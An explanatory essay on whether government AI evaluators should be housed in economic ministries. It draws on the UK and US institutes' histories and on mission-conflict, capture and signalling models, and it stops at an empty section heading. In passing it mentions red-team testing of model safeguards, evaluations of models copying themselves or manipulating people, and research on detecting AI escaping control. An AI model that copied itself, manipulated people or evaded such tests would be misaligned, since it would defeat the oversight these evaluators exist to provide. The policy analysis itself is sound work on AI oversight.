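# Arguments for and against housing AI evaluators in economic ministries

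## What AI evaluators do, where governments house them, and the arguments in outline

An AI evaluator is a government body that tests AI models and reports what it finds, usually without the power to forbid or license them. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea had followed by the end of 2024. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators try to find out, for instance, how much a new model would help someone planning a cyberattack or trying to build a biological weapon.

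Most governments put their AI evaluator in or under an economic ministry, a department whose main task is growth, trade, industry or innovation. Supporters think such a ministry gives the evaluator advantages it could hardly get elsewhere, above all cooperation from AI companies. Critics think a department that promotes an industry is badly suited to house the people who examine it.

The two leading evaluators both changed position within government in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office in July. The US center stayed in the Commerce Department, but in the autumn the White House began bringing the center's senior staff closer to itself. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since become the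 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### From access to report

An evaluator first needs the model. If the developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the evaluator can download them without anyone's permission. The US center, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Only the developer has a closed model before its release, so testing it at that stage, called pre-deployment testing, requires either the developer's cooperation or a legal duty. Both leading evaluators rely on cooperation. The center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among its tasks, and the British arrangement is also voluntary.

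Staff then choose or write tasks, run the model on them and score the results. In a cyber test, the model might have to break into a practice network. Testers grade such tasks by how long a human expert would need, which lets them compare successive models. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the UK's AI Security Institute had tracked how long a cyber task the best models could be relied on to finish. By its figures, that length had been doubling every five months from late 2024 onwards, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. To test a model's safeguards, testers act as attackers and try to extract help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The institute also studies whether models can copy themselves, carry out AI research alone or manipulate people. Before its move, it reported more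 than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year for this work.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, in a review of AI governance, that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. A tester who gets a model to complete an attack has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model is harmless or that the tester had too few days, the wrong tools or little wish to succeed. An alarming result can therefore often be judged on its own evidence, while the reliability of a reassuring one depends on the evaluator's skill and candour.

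The developer usually sees the results early, while it can still fix faults before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Ministers, officials and allied governments see the results next, and parliaments and the public then see some of them. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. It also warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day.

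How widely an evaluator shares its results affects what companies will show it later. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the evaluators' information by the risk of sharing it with their counterparts abroad. The paper judged that evaluation standards could go to everyone. It favored withholding pre-release test results by default until the model was out, and considered sharing them doubtful after that. Results might leak to rivals, and companies that lose trust in an evaluator may stop giving it information unless the law compels them.

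### Evaluators and regulators

A regulator has legal power to set rules, to grant or refuse permission, or to punish. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. An AI evaluator does the equivalent of the crash test and sometimes publishes the data, but it sets no rules.

AI evaluators normally lack enforcement powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or an equivalent, and found that none of the institutes had such powers. The first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, can neither force a company to pause a release nor sanction it, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems escaping control.

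A body in this position depends on the goodwill of the companies, as the UK institute found in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Access returned after 17 days. Britain had no law to invoke in the meantime, and housing the institute in a different department would not have changed that.

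Private testing organisations also depend on companies' consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluations of frontier models typically happen when the company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. A government evaluator is publicly funded, so it avoids the conflict of interest that comes with a client's fee, but it still needs the company's invitation.

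An evaluator without powers also depends on being believed. It cannot give orders, so its findings have an effect only if a developer, a minister or a customer takes them seriously enough to act. Credibility here means the degree to which outsiders are justified in changing their beliefs because of what a body publishes or does not publish. Unlike a regulator, which can levy fines even if nobody trusts it, an evaluator has very little influence without credibility, so where it is housed in government matters more than it normally would for a small technical unit.

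### Who houses them in December 2026

The UK institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet, under the reorganisation set out in the office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The US center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

Japan founded its institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy and trade ministry. Canada put its institute in the department for innovation, science and economic development the same year, and Australia announced in November 2025 that its institute would be in the industry and science department. South Korea's institute started in 2024 within a state-funded electronics laboratory affiliated with the science ministry. France's institute, which dates from January 2025, is a network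 of existing bodies rather than a new agency, and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry.

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy. It comes closest to being a regulator, because the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine its provider. These powers formally belong to the Commission, but the Office carries out the work involved.

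Much of the world has nothing comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits.

### Five possible homes

The alternatives in this debate come down to five.

- An economic ministry has growth, trade, industry or innovation as its main task. The US Commerce Department is one, and so was the British technology department.
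- A science body exists to measure or discover things, and its standing rests on the quality of its methods. NIST and the Korean laboratory are of this kind.
- An independent agency is a public body whose head, budget or publications the law protects from direction by a minister or president. None of the eight evaluators above began as a free-standing agency with such protection.
- A security agency works on intelligence, defence or cybersecurity. It can handle secrets, and it also keeps them.
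- The centre of government consists of the offices that serve a head of government directly, such as the Cabinet Office or the White House.

These categories overlap. NIST is a science body inside an economic ministry, so defenders of the US center's location can accurately call it scientific and critics can accurately call it commercial. The French arrangement joins the centre of government, the security services and the economy ministry. The centre of government may also have an interest in growth. When the British government reorganised in July 2026, it described the new centre as an "engine room" for economic growth and created an AI Taskforce there whose job includes pursuing AI's opportunities for growth and prosperity. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to that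 taskforce.

### The arguments for an economic ministry

Supporters first argue that an economic ministry gives evaluators access to industry. Companies already deal with the ministry regularly on investment, exports and standards, and have less to fear from it than from a body that can fine them. NIST describes the US center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing.

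Supporters of housing evaluators in an economic ministry also expect it to recruit technical staff more easily. Such ministries often already run laboratories and standards bodies, and they are used to hiring from business. The UK institute, which developed within the technology department, describes itself as "like a startup in the government" and has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

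Another argument for using an existing department is speed. A minister can open a unit there, pay for it from the department's budget and sign voluntary agreements with developers without a new law. An independent agency generally needs a statute, which may take years, while developers release new models every few months.

Finally, supporters hope that an economic ministry would protect evaluators politically. A testing body that also serves competitiveness has business allies and a cabinet minister to speak for it, so it is more likely to survive a government that dislikes the "safety" label.

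### The arguments against

Critics point to mission conflict, which occurs when an organisation has two goals and work on one harms or crowds out the other. A ministry that wants its country's AI companies to grow has a motive to delay, soften or underfund work that could embarrass them. The US center itself both assesses the dangers of models and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies.

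Capture is a slower process in which a public body comes to favour the interests of the industry it examines, and it can happen without bribes or orders. *Signals in the Noise* attributes the risk to the same closeness to industry that gives evaluators their access, and adds that this closeness reduces the willingness to pursue tougher enforcement.

Critics also doubt the credibility of the findings. If an evaluator's parent department, which funds it and can direct it, benefits from favorable findings, outsiders cannot easily tell whether those findings are accurate. They may then disbelieve reassuring results even from an honest evaluator.

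The last objection is that an evaluator inside a ministry is exposed to its minister's priorities. When the technology secretary renamed the UK institute in February 2025, the announcement to the UK Parliament said that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The minister presented this as what the team had always done, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the mandate as having shifted twice in 15 months. Critics fear that if one minister can narrow the institute's work by announcement, another can narrow it further.

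### What location is supposed to affect

In all of these arguments, the evaluator's place in government affects something else, usually its independence. Independence has several parts, and a body can have some without the others. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades oversight bodies on a scale from no specified independence to a strong statutory guarantee, and it puts legal authority, such as the power to investigate or fine, on the same scale. For an evaluator, it is better to separate the two, because a law could protect its findings from interference without giving it power over any company. Without legal authority, independence can be divided into four components.

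One is the appointment and dismissal of the head. The US center had a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days of being hired, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Even if a parent department never interferes with a test, it can also limit how many tests the evaluator runs through the budget. The same report put the US center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

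The choice of what to test is easier to overlook because it leaves no suppressed report. According to NIST's page, the US center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. An evaluator may run every test on its list perfectly and still miss a danger that someone else left off the list.

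The fourth component is the right to publish. By August 2026, the US center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and Congress had begun to ask why. In Britain, the institute's November letter became public the day after it was sent, but the decision was the prime minister's. Burnham told the committee, "I will make this letter public this afternoon", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

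An evaluator's formal location does not determine any of the four by itself. The US center had the same parent department throughout 2026, yet that year it lost two directors and stopped publishing. The line of command can also change when the parent department does not. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the center. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that findings might now be muted out of deference to the technology industry, a fear others also have about the Commerce Department. Some observers saw an advantage in the change, since an evaluator nearer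 the president might gain prominence and money.

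## What regulatory-design theory predicts about mission conflict, capture and credibility

Expecting a commerce department to mute alarming findings means predicting how its officials will respond to rewards and pressure. Economists and legal scholars have studied such responses for decades, mostly in companies, regulators and central banks. Their models apply only partly to AI evaluators, because an evaluator gives no orders, depends on the companies it tests and produces little except information.

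### Mission conflict

The best-known model of mission conflict was originally a theory of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should reward a worker who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In one example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers then spend more time on the basic skills being tested and less on creative thinking, which the test does not cover, so a flat salary might serve the pupils better.

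In the model, the employer sees only a noisy signal of the effort that goes into each task, and ties pay to that signal. Workers dislike risk and want compensation when luck affects their pay, so a strong reward becomes more expensive as the signal gets noisier. For tasks that do not affect each other, the best reward per unit of effort is

reward = B / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where B is what a unit of effort is worth to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort on the task becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

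A technology department might both court investors and test AI models, with a unit of effort on either task worth 12 to the government. Investment is easy to count, and if the figures contain no noise, the reward for that task is the full 12. The number of hazards found is a much poorer measure of the testers' effort, because it also depends on how many hazards there were, and nobody can count the ones they missed. If r × c × σ² equals 1 for testing, the reward for that task is 6.

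Those rewards would be right if the two tasks drew on different people. Suppose instead that they compete for the same officials, whose burden is ½(i² + h² + ih), where i is effort on investment and h is effort on hazards. The last term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. Officials add effort to each task until the extra burden equals the reward, so i + ½h equals the investment reward and h + ½i equals the hazard reward. Solving the two equations for three levels of the investment reward gives these results:

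| Investment reward | Hazard reward | Effort on investment | Effort on hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

At the full investment reward, officials stop looking for hazards, even though nobody told them to and the reward for finding hazards hasn't changed. Their total effort rises from 8 to 12, so the department looks busier. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, which allows for competing tasks, the best investment reward here is 9. This is less than investment is worth, and the reward is reduced only to protect the search for hazards. If officials could shift effort freely between the tasks, and neglecting hazards made all the other work worthless, the best contract would be a fixed wage with no reward for investment.

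All this assumes that work on one task makes the other harder. If it made the other easier, the sign of the ih term would reverse, and raising the investment reward from 6 to 12 would increase the effort on hazards from 12 to 16. Supporters of economic ministries can point to real cases of this. Testers who find a fault that the developer fixes before release serve both goals, because the developer then has a better product to sell. But critics worry about findings that call for a delayed release, which serve only the safety goal.

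Testers in a specialised unit do not also have to attract investors, so the model is little guide to how carefully they work. It applies better to the minister and senior officials above them, who divide posts, money and their own attention between the two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to monitor to one worker and the easiest to another, who can then have strong rewards without neglecting other work. A dedicated testing unit inside a ministry separates the tasks in this way for its staff, but the minister still answers for both. The model therefore gives more reason to expect a small budget or a short list of tests than careless testing.

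The theory also assumes a single employer who knows what each task is worth and can pay by results, which fits government badly. A ministry answers to a head of government, a finance ministry and a legislature, which may disagree about what a discovered hazard is worth, and civil servants mostly earn fixed salaries. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, addressed some of these difficulties when applying the theory to American federal agencies. Congress and the president can still reward or punish an agency through its budget, jurisdiction, hearings and the dismissal of its political appointees. These tools are blunt, and using them takes up the time of politicians who delegated the work to save time.

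Biber predicts that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its staff want what Congress wants. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which must both supply timber and protect wildlife, and which some observers accuse of favouring timber.

An agency might stop neglecting a goal if it found a way to measure it. Biber doubted that many would do so unprompted, since habit and the professional outlook of staff favour the main mission, and some things, such as the condition of rare and secretive species, are hard to measure anyway. AI evaluators have an easier task than foresters because they can ask outsiders to plant known flaws in a model and record how many their own testers find. A ministry could publish this detection rate as a measure of part of its hazard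 work.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modelled officials who work for reputation instead of pay. Good results make these officials look able, which helps their careers. Giving an agency several missions weakens this motive, especially if outsiders are unsure which mission the agency was pursuing. More tasks typically mean less effort in total, which one of the three later summarised with the adage "grasp all, lose all". Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, added that managers with a single mission cannot excuse a failure by saying they were busy with something else. When an agency receives new missions without new money, its leaders may also shift resources to the mission preferred by the politicians who influence their careers.

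This argument applies to the evaluator's own mission as well as its parent department's. The US center would have to both test models and oppose foreign regulation wherever it was housed. A testing body with one narrow task inside a broad ministry could have a clearer mission. But the reputation model assumes that outsiders can see results, and much of an evaluator's work is confidential. It also assumes that officials want the good opinion of people who value the mission, yet a talented tester's next employer may well be an AI company. Tirole also acknowledges that unforeseen events can require an agency with a narrow mission to go beyond its task. That is a serious drawback when the dangers change with every generation of models.

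### The case for combining, and for advice from outside

Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, reviewed a large body of research on how governments organise regulators and concluded that every design has drawbacks. Combining missions can make goals ambiguous and reduce employees' motivation, but it can also let people share information and avoid duplicating work. In an economic ministry, for instance, officials who discuss data centres with a developer may hear about a coming model months before its release and can tell the testers to get ready. Testers can also warn officials who are about to buy or promote the model.

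Putting testers and trade officials in the same ministry does not guarantee that they will share information. Carrigan and Poole found that the physical distance between divisions, the mix of professions among staff and the integration of procedures can reinforce or undo the intended effects of the formal structure. Two units of one ministry may barely talk to each other, while staff from two departments may work very well together in a shared secure room. The information argument for housing testers in a ministry is therefore strongest when the ministry can show that they and its trade officials exchange information without the trade officials editing the findings.

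Separating the evaluator from the ministry creates coordination work. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, treat coordination as an inevitable challenge wherever a legislature delegates to several agencies. A separate AI evaluator would still need to coordinate with the ministry that handles the industry, the intelligence services that hold classified threat information and the bodies that regulate medicine or finance.

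One way to get a neglected goal onto a ministry's agenda is to let another agency argue for it. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman described this in 2005 as public agencies acting as lobbyists, with one agency taking part in another's decisions so that the second does not systematically ignore certain values. Biber explains that the lobbying agency's comments carry little or no legal force. They work if they persuade the deciding agency, are politically awkward to reject, or push it to measure what it has neglected. At the other extreme, an agency can have the power to block another's decision. The US Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to this when other agencies have to consult it about endangered species, because citizens can sue to enforce the requirement. Blocking powers are more effective than comments, but they lead to litigation and take up more of politicians' time.

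A separate body that can only advise is easy to ignore under some fairly common conditions. The ministry may be free to decide without responding to the advice. The advice may arrive after the decision, or rest on evidence that the ministry cannot check and the public cannot see. The body may know too little because it lost the contact with industry that came with its old position. And the head of government may not care enough to intervene.

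Procedure can remove some of these weaknesses. When the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission renews a hydroelectric dam's licence, fish and wildlife agencies send it recommendations, and it must deliberate on each one in two stages. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) analyses 933 of these decisions across 72 projects, which was possible only because the process produces an answer to every recommendation. Technology and commerce departments have no similar obligation to answer an AI evaluator.

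The alternative is to have separate agencies argue for opposing goals and someone such as a prime minister settle the dispute. Tirole notes, from work with Dewatripont, that this may be better than having a single agency weigh all the goals. On this view, an evaluator should be able to reach the decision-maker without going through the economic ministry. The British institute gained that kind of access in 2026, and its November letter went straight to the prime minister. The arrangement depends on the decision-maker having time for the dispute and no strong stake in one side, but prime ministers are usually short of time and often want growth.

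### Capture

In capture theory, a developer has far more reason to press its case than any member of the public does, because it may gain or lose a great deal from a single evaluation while each of them has little at stake. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, asked how lawmakers can protect an agency from such one-sided pressure. American lawyers usually identify an independent agency by three features: the president can remove its heads only for good cause, several members lead it jointly, and it need not send its rules to the White House for cost-benefit review. Barkow argued that other features are often just as important. Gillian Metzger's 2011 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, lists these as guaranteed funding, expertise requirements, limits on the "revolving door" between agency and industry, relationships with other agencies and the states, and the ability to gather and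 publish information, testify to Congress and go to court.

An evaluator makes no rules, so exemption from the review of rules would not help it. Much of the longer list would be valuable, and a legislature could grant it without moving the evaluator. It could fix the budget for five years, guarantee a right to publish and make testers wait before they join a company whose models they examined. The waiting period could make recruitment harder, since engineers may not leave a developer for government if they cannot easily go back.

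Inspectors general, who investigate waste and fraud in American departments, are a working example of protection inside a parent body. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010), a reply to Barkow, called them fiercely independent and said they have nearly unlimited access to documents and know things about their departments that outsiders don't. Their protection did not stop President Trump from dismissing more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

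An agency's legal independence can differ a good deal from its independence in practice. Carrigan and Poole take this lesson from central banks, where researchers can check whether a bank finances the government's debt, regardless of its statute. Turnover among central bank heads is another sign, and the independence of the US center, which lost two directors in 2026, would look weak by that standard. Central banks are easier to judge than evaluators, though, because everyone can see the inflation rate.

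Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, compared 321 US federal agencies on 50 structural features and showed that independence can take many forms. There is much less evidence on which features change how agencies behave. *Agency Design and Political Control*, a Yale Law Journal article, found virtually no empirical work linking an agency's design to its responsiveness to politicians. Barkow's list is therefore a set of reasoned proposals, and nobody can say how much protection each item provides.

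Capture is also hard to diagnose. Bagley gives the example of the American pipeline safety agency, whose diligence was questioned after a gas explosion killed seven people in California in 2010. The industry might have captured the agency, but the agency might equally have lacked money, legal authority or competent staff. To establish capture, an investigator has to show that the agency would have been more zealous without the industry's pressure. Bagley adds that capture is a matter of degree and that officials can take part in it in good faith. Capture could likewise explain the US center's silence about some test results in 2026, but so could a political decision by the White House or a shortage of staff.

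#### Splitting the examiner

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort proposed a different defence in a 1999 article on separating regulators. In their model, a company has private information that would cost it money if revealed, and regulators who learn part of it may keep quiet in return for a favour. If the government divides the task between two regulators, each with its own piece of the information, each has less discretion to trade for favours and must bargain without knowing what the other has learned. This makes it cheaper for the government to prevent collusion. This argument for separation doesn't apply if regulators are entirely honest.

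As a rough illustration, suppose hiding a fault is worth 10 to a developer, and an examiner who stays quiet expects to lose 6 from reputational damage and the risk of discovery. The developer can afford to compensate one examiner. If two examiners can each reveal the fault, the developer would have to pay them 12 in total, which is more than hiding the fault is worth.

The government in Laffont and Martimort's model can design payments for the regulators and the firm, and the regulators do not collude with one another. An AI evaluator sets no prices or subsidies, and its rewards for honesty are vague. A developer is more likely to offer early access and future jobs than money. A more serious problem for the argument is that a developer that can refuse testing does not need to offer favours in return for silence. It can refuse to deal with the second evaluator, or show each one so little that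 neither finds the fault. Splitting the work would protect findings better if the law gave both evaluators a right to access the AI model.

#### Capture through ideas and acquaintances

Regulators can be captured without expecting any personal benefit. Engstrom (2013) describes a newer theory, "cultural" or "cognitive" capture, in which an industry leads regulators to share its views. James Kwak, a legal scholar, developed the idea in an essay on the financial crisis. He argued that regulators may adopt the views of people they see as like themselves, people whose status they admire, or people they know and meet often. These influences leave little evidence.

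AI companies could capture evaluators through all three routes. Testers often share training and vocabulary with the developers' staff, the leading laboratories have great prestige among engineers, and pre-deployment testing puts the two groups in regular contact. Kwak suggested consulting independent experts and appointing internal "devil's advocates" to oppose the prevailing view. An evaluator could take both measures in any department.

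The risk of capture comes partly from contact with industry and partly from the ministry. Testing closed models brings dependence on companies for access, the prospect of jobs with them and a shared outlook, and these pressures would remain if the evaluator moved to an independent agency or the Cabinet Office. The UK institute had already left the technology department when it lost access to new models in September 2026. Placing an evaluator in a ministry adds another route to capture, because a company that cannot influence the testers can complain to the minister who controls their budget and appoints their head. The minister will be sympathetic if their success depends on that company's investment.

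Moving the evaluator closes that route but may open another. Companies can also lobby a prime minister or president, and Carrigan and Poole list capture among the possible drawbacks of independence, since an agency insulated from politicians may have fewer people to limit the industry's influence on it. The strongest case for a move is therefore narrower than critics sometimes suggest. A move would protect the evaluator's budget and its head from a minister with a particular commercial interest, but would do little about the habits of thought that testers acquire from developers.

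Tai (2019) argues that the word "capture" conflates industry influence with social harm, and that scholars should analyse them separately. In AI evaluation, a developer who explains how its safeguards work has influenced a test, probably for the better. The harm begins when the developer can change the verdict, or when the testers stop looking for faults the developer would rather they didn't find.

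### Credibility

Even a well-run evaluator may not be believed. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of how a speaker's known interest limits what the speaker can convey. In an AI version, a ministry knows how hazardous an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public initially regards every value as equally likely. The public hears the ministry's message and then chooses a level of precaution. The public wants precaution to equal the hazard, while the ministry wants it lower by an amount b, the bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wanted. The message itself does not affect either side's loss, nobody can check it, and the public knows b.

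Exact reporting breaks down under these conditions. If the public believed each number, the ministry would understate every one, and the public would learn to stop believing them. Coarse messages such as "low" and "high" can still be credible, because calling a high risk "low" would be a large lie that led to less precaution than even the ministry wants.

At the boundary between two neighbouring messages, the ministry must be indifferent between them, given that the public responds to each with the midpoint of its range. Each range must therefore be 4b wider than the next more hazardous one. If the narrowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be positive, the largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest integer N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

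| Bias b | Most messages possible | Hazard range of each message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53; 0.53 to 0.87; 0.87 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.9; 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, so the message conveys nothing |

With a bias of 0.2, "low" covers nine-tenths of the scale. People who hear it will expect an average hazard of 0.45, compared with 0.5 if the ministry had said nothing. Hearing "high" would raise their estimate to 0.95. A ministry known to favour growth can therefore raise an alarm and be believed, but can hardly reassure anybody. The pattern reverses for a body known to prefer too much precaution, perhaps a security agency whose budget grows with the threat. People would learn more from its reassurances than from its alarms. Moving an evaluator out of an economic ministry improves its credibility in general only if the new parent's bias is smaller, not just in the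 opposite direction.

The model assumes that nobody can check a message, but other experts can often repeat an evaluator's successful attack. The limits in the table therefore apply mainly to summary judgments, such as a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model also describes a single exchange, while an evaluator reports on one AI model after another and can build up a record that later events confirm or contradict. It treats the exact bias as known, which in practice it is not. Finally, the ministry's bias affects the message only if the ministry controls what is written, since testers who write and publish their own reports may have no wish to play down a hazard.

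#### What silence means

Officials who cannot falsify a result may still be able to withhold it. Suppose 20% of new models are hazardous, and tests catch 90% of those and never flag a safe one. Out of 1,000 tested models, 200 are hazardous and 800 are safe. The tests catch 180 of the hazardous models and miss 20.

If the evaluator publishes every bad result, the public hears nothing about 820 models, of which 20 are hazardous. The probability that one of these models is hazardous is therefore about 2.4%, down from 20% before evaluation. If officials suppress half of the bad results, the unreported group grows to 910 models, including 110 hazardous ones, and the probability falls only to about 12%. If they publish nothing, the public learns nothing from the absence of a bad result, and the probability stays at 20%.

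Better tests do little for the public if officials suppress the results. Suppose the evaluator improves its detection rate from 90% to 99% while officials still hide half of the bad results. The tests now miss only 2 hazardous models, but officials hide another 99, so a model with no reported hazard still has about an 11% chance of being hazardous. With full publication, the same improvement would have reduced that chance to about 0.25%. Spending on technical skill therefore mainly benefits the officials who see all the results.

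Suspicion alone can have the same effect as suppression. Suppose an evaluator publishes every bad result, but outsiders think it equally likely to publish all of them or none. When they hear nothing about a model, they are justified in putting the probability of a hazard at about 12%, the same as if officials had suppressed half of the bad results. If they knew the evaluator published everything, the figure would be 2.4%. This is the most solid part of the case against an economic ministry, because it requires no misconduct, only a visible motive to suppress results and no visible safeguard against it.

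Defenders of quiet cooperation can fairly reply that the example assumes every unpublished hazard remains in the model, whereas a developer who learns of a fault before release may fix it. If developers fixed everything the tests caught, only 20 of the 1,000 released models, or 2%, would be hazardous, and publishing the original results would make little difference to safety. But outsiders would have to know that developers had made the repairs and that they had worked. An evaluator could tell them this without describing any attack, by announcing that it had found serious faults, that the developer had changed the model and that a second test had not found the faults again.

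The calculation also assumes that outsiders know which models the evaluator tested and how good the tests were. Evaluators do not always disclose either, so if no result is published for a model, it may be because the evaluator never tested it. Real tests also raise some false alarms, and officials are more likely to suppress the most embarrassing results than a random half. A list of every model tested, published on a fixed date with a brief result for each, would remove some of this uncertainty even if the details stayed secret.

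A law could require such a list from an evaluator in any department. Some American statutes already limit the president's control over what particular agencies tell Congress. Richardson (2020) collects these "independent-reporting requirements" and argues for using them more widely, because Congress otherwise depends on the president for much of what it learns about agencies' expert views. In the example, a rule of this kind would lower the probability behind a silence from 12% towards 2.4% while leaving the evaluator in the same department. It would not reveal hazards that a minister had kept off the list of things to test.

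## The UK institute in the technology department and its move to the Cabinet Office

The UK institute has the longest record of any government AI evaluator. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose main task was innovation and growth, until it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The move allows only a rough comparison between an economic ministry and the centre of government, because the people running the institute had access to the prime minister from the start.

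### The 2023 taskforce

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in DSIT, a department created two months earlier. Ministers wanted the taskforce to make advanced AI safe, and also to build up British capability and spread the technology through the economy. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and its chair reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

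In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, and announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, the government left work on industrial capability and public-sector uses with other teams in DSIT. The testers therefore had one task inside a department that had several, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends.

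The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for public testing: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, governments could provide publicly accountable evaluations, and only governments could run tests that drew on very sensitive national security knowledge. None of these reasons requires housing the institute in an economic ministry, and the last, if anything, favours a security agency.

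The British case never tested an economic ministry without outside support, because the institute had a line to the prime minister. If the institute did well inside DSIT, Downing Street's backing may be the reason, and a government that copied the location without the backing might end up with a much weaker body. The case can still show whether a growth department weakens an evaluator that has strong backing from elsewhere in government.

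### Speed without a statute

Hogarth's team did not have to wait for Parliament, and the early dates support the argument that an existing department is quick.

| Date | Step | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announces the taskforce and £100 million | 0 |
| June 2023 | Three developers promise access | 2 |
| November 2023 | The institute opens | 7 |
| May 2024 | The institute publishes its first results, on five unnamed models | 13 |
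| June 2024 | Anthropic confirms that the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | 14 |

Unlike the AI institute, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of risky research, waited for a law that limits ministers' control over it. The government announced ARIA in February 2021, Parliament passed the act a year later, and the agency was established in January 2023, 23 months after the announcement. Its staff then had to start work. The AI institute had been publishing results for most of a year by the same point.

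Any existing department could have offered the same speed, though. The Cabinet Office or an intelligence agency could also have opened a unit in 2023 and paid for it from its budget, and in 2026 the government moved the whole institute by announcement. Speed is therefore a reason not to start with an independent statutory agency, but it does not favour an economic ministry over other bodies that could house the institute without a new law.

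The institute was slower to get access to the models. In April 2024, ten months after the developers made their promises to Sunak, Politico reported that most of them had still not let the institute test a model before release. A friendly parent department and a public promise to a prime minister had not been enough to secure early access from most developers.

Ministers set up the institute without legislation. According to a briefing by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the state to license frontier developers, the government later promised to make the institute a statutory body. It made the promise in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an official growth strategy published in January 2025. The institute still had no legal right of access when the White House intervened in September 2026.

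### What the testing produced

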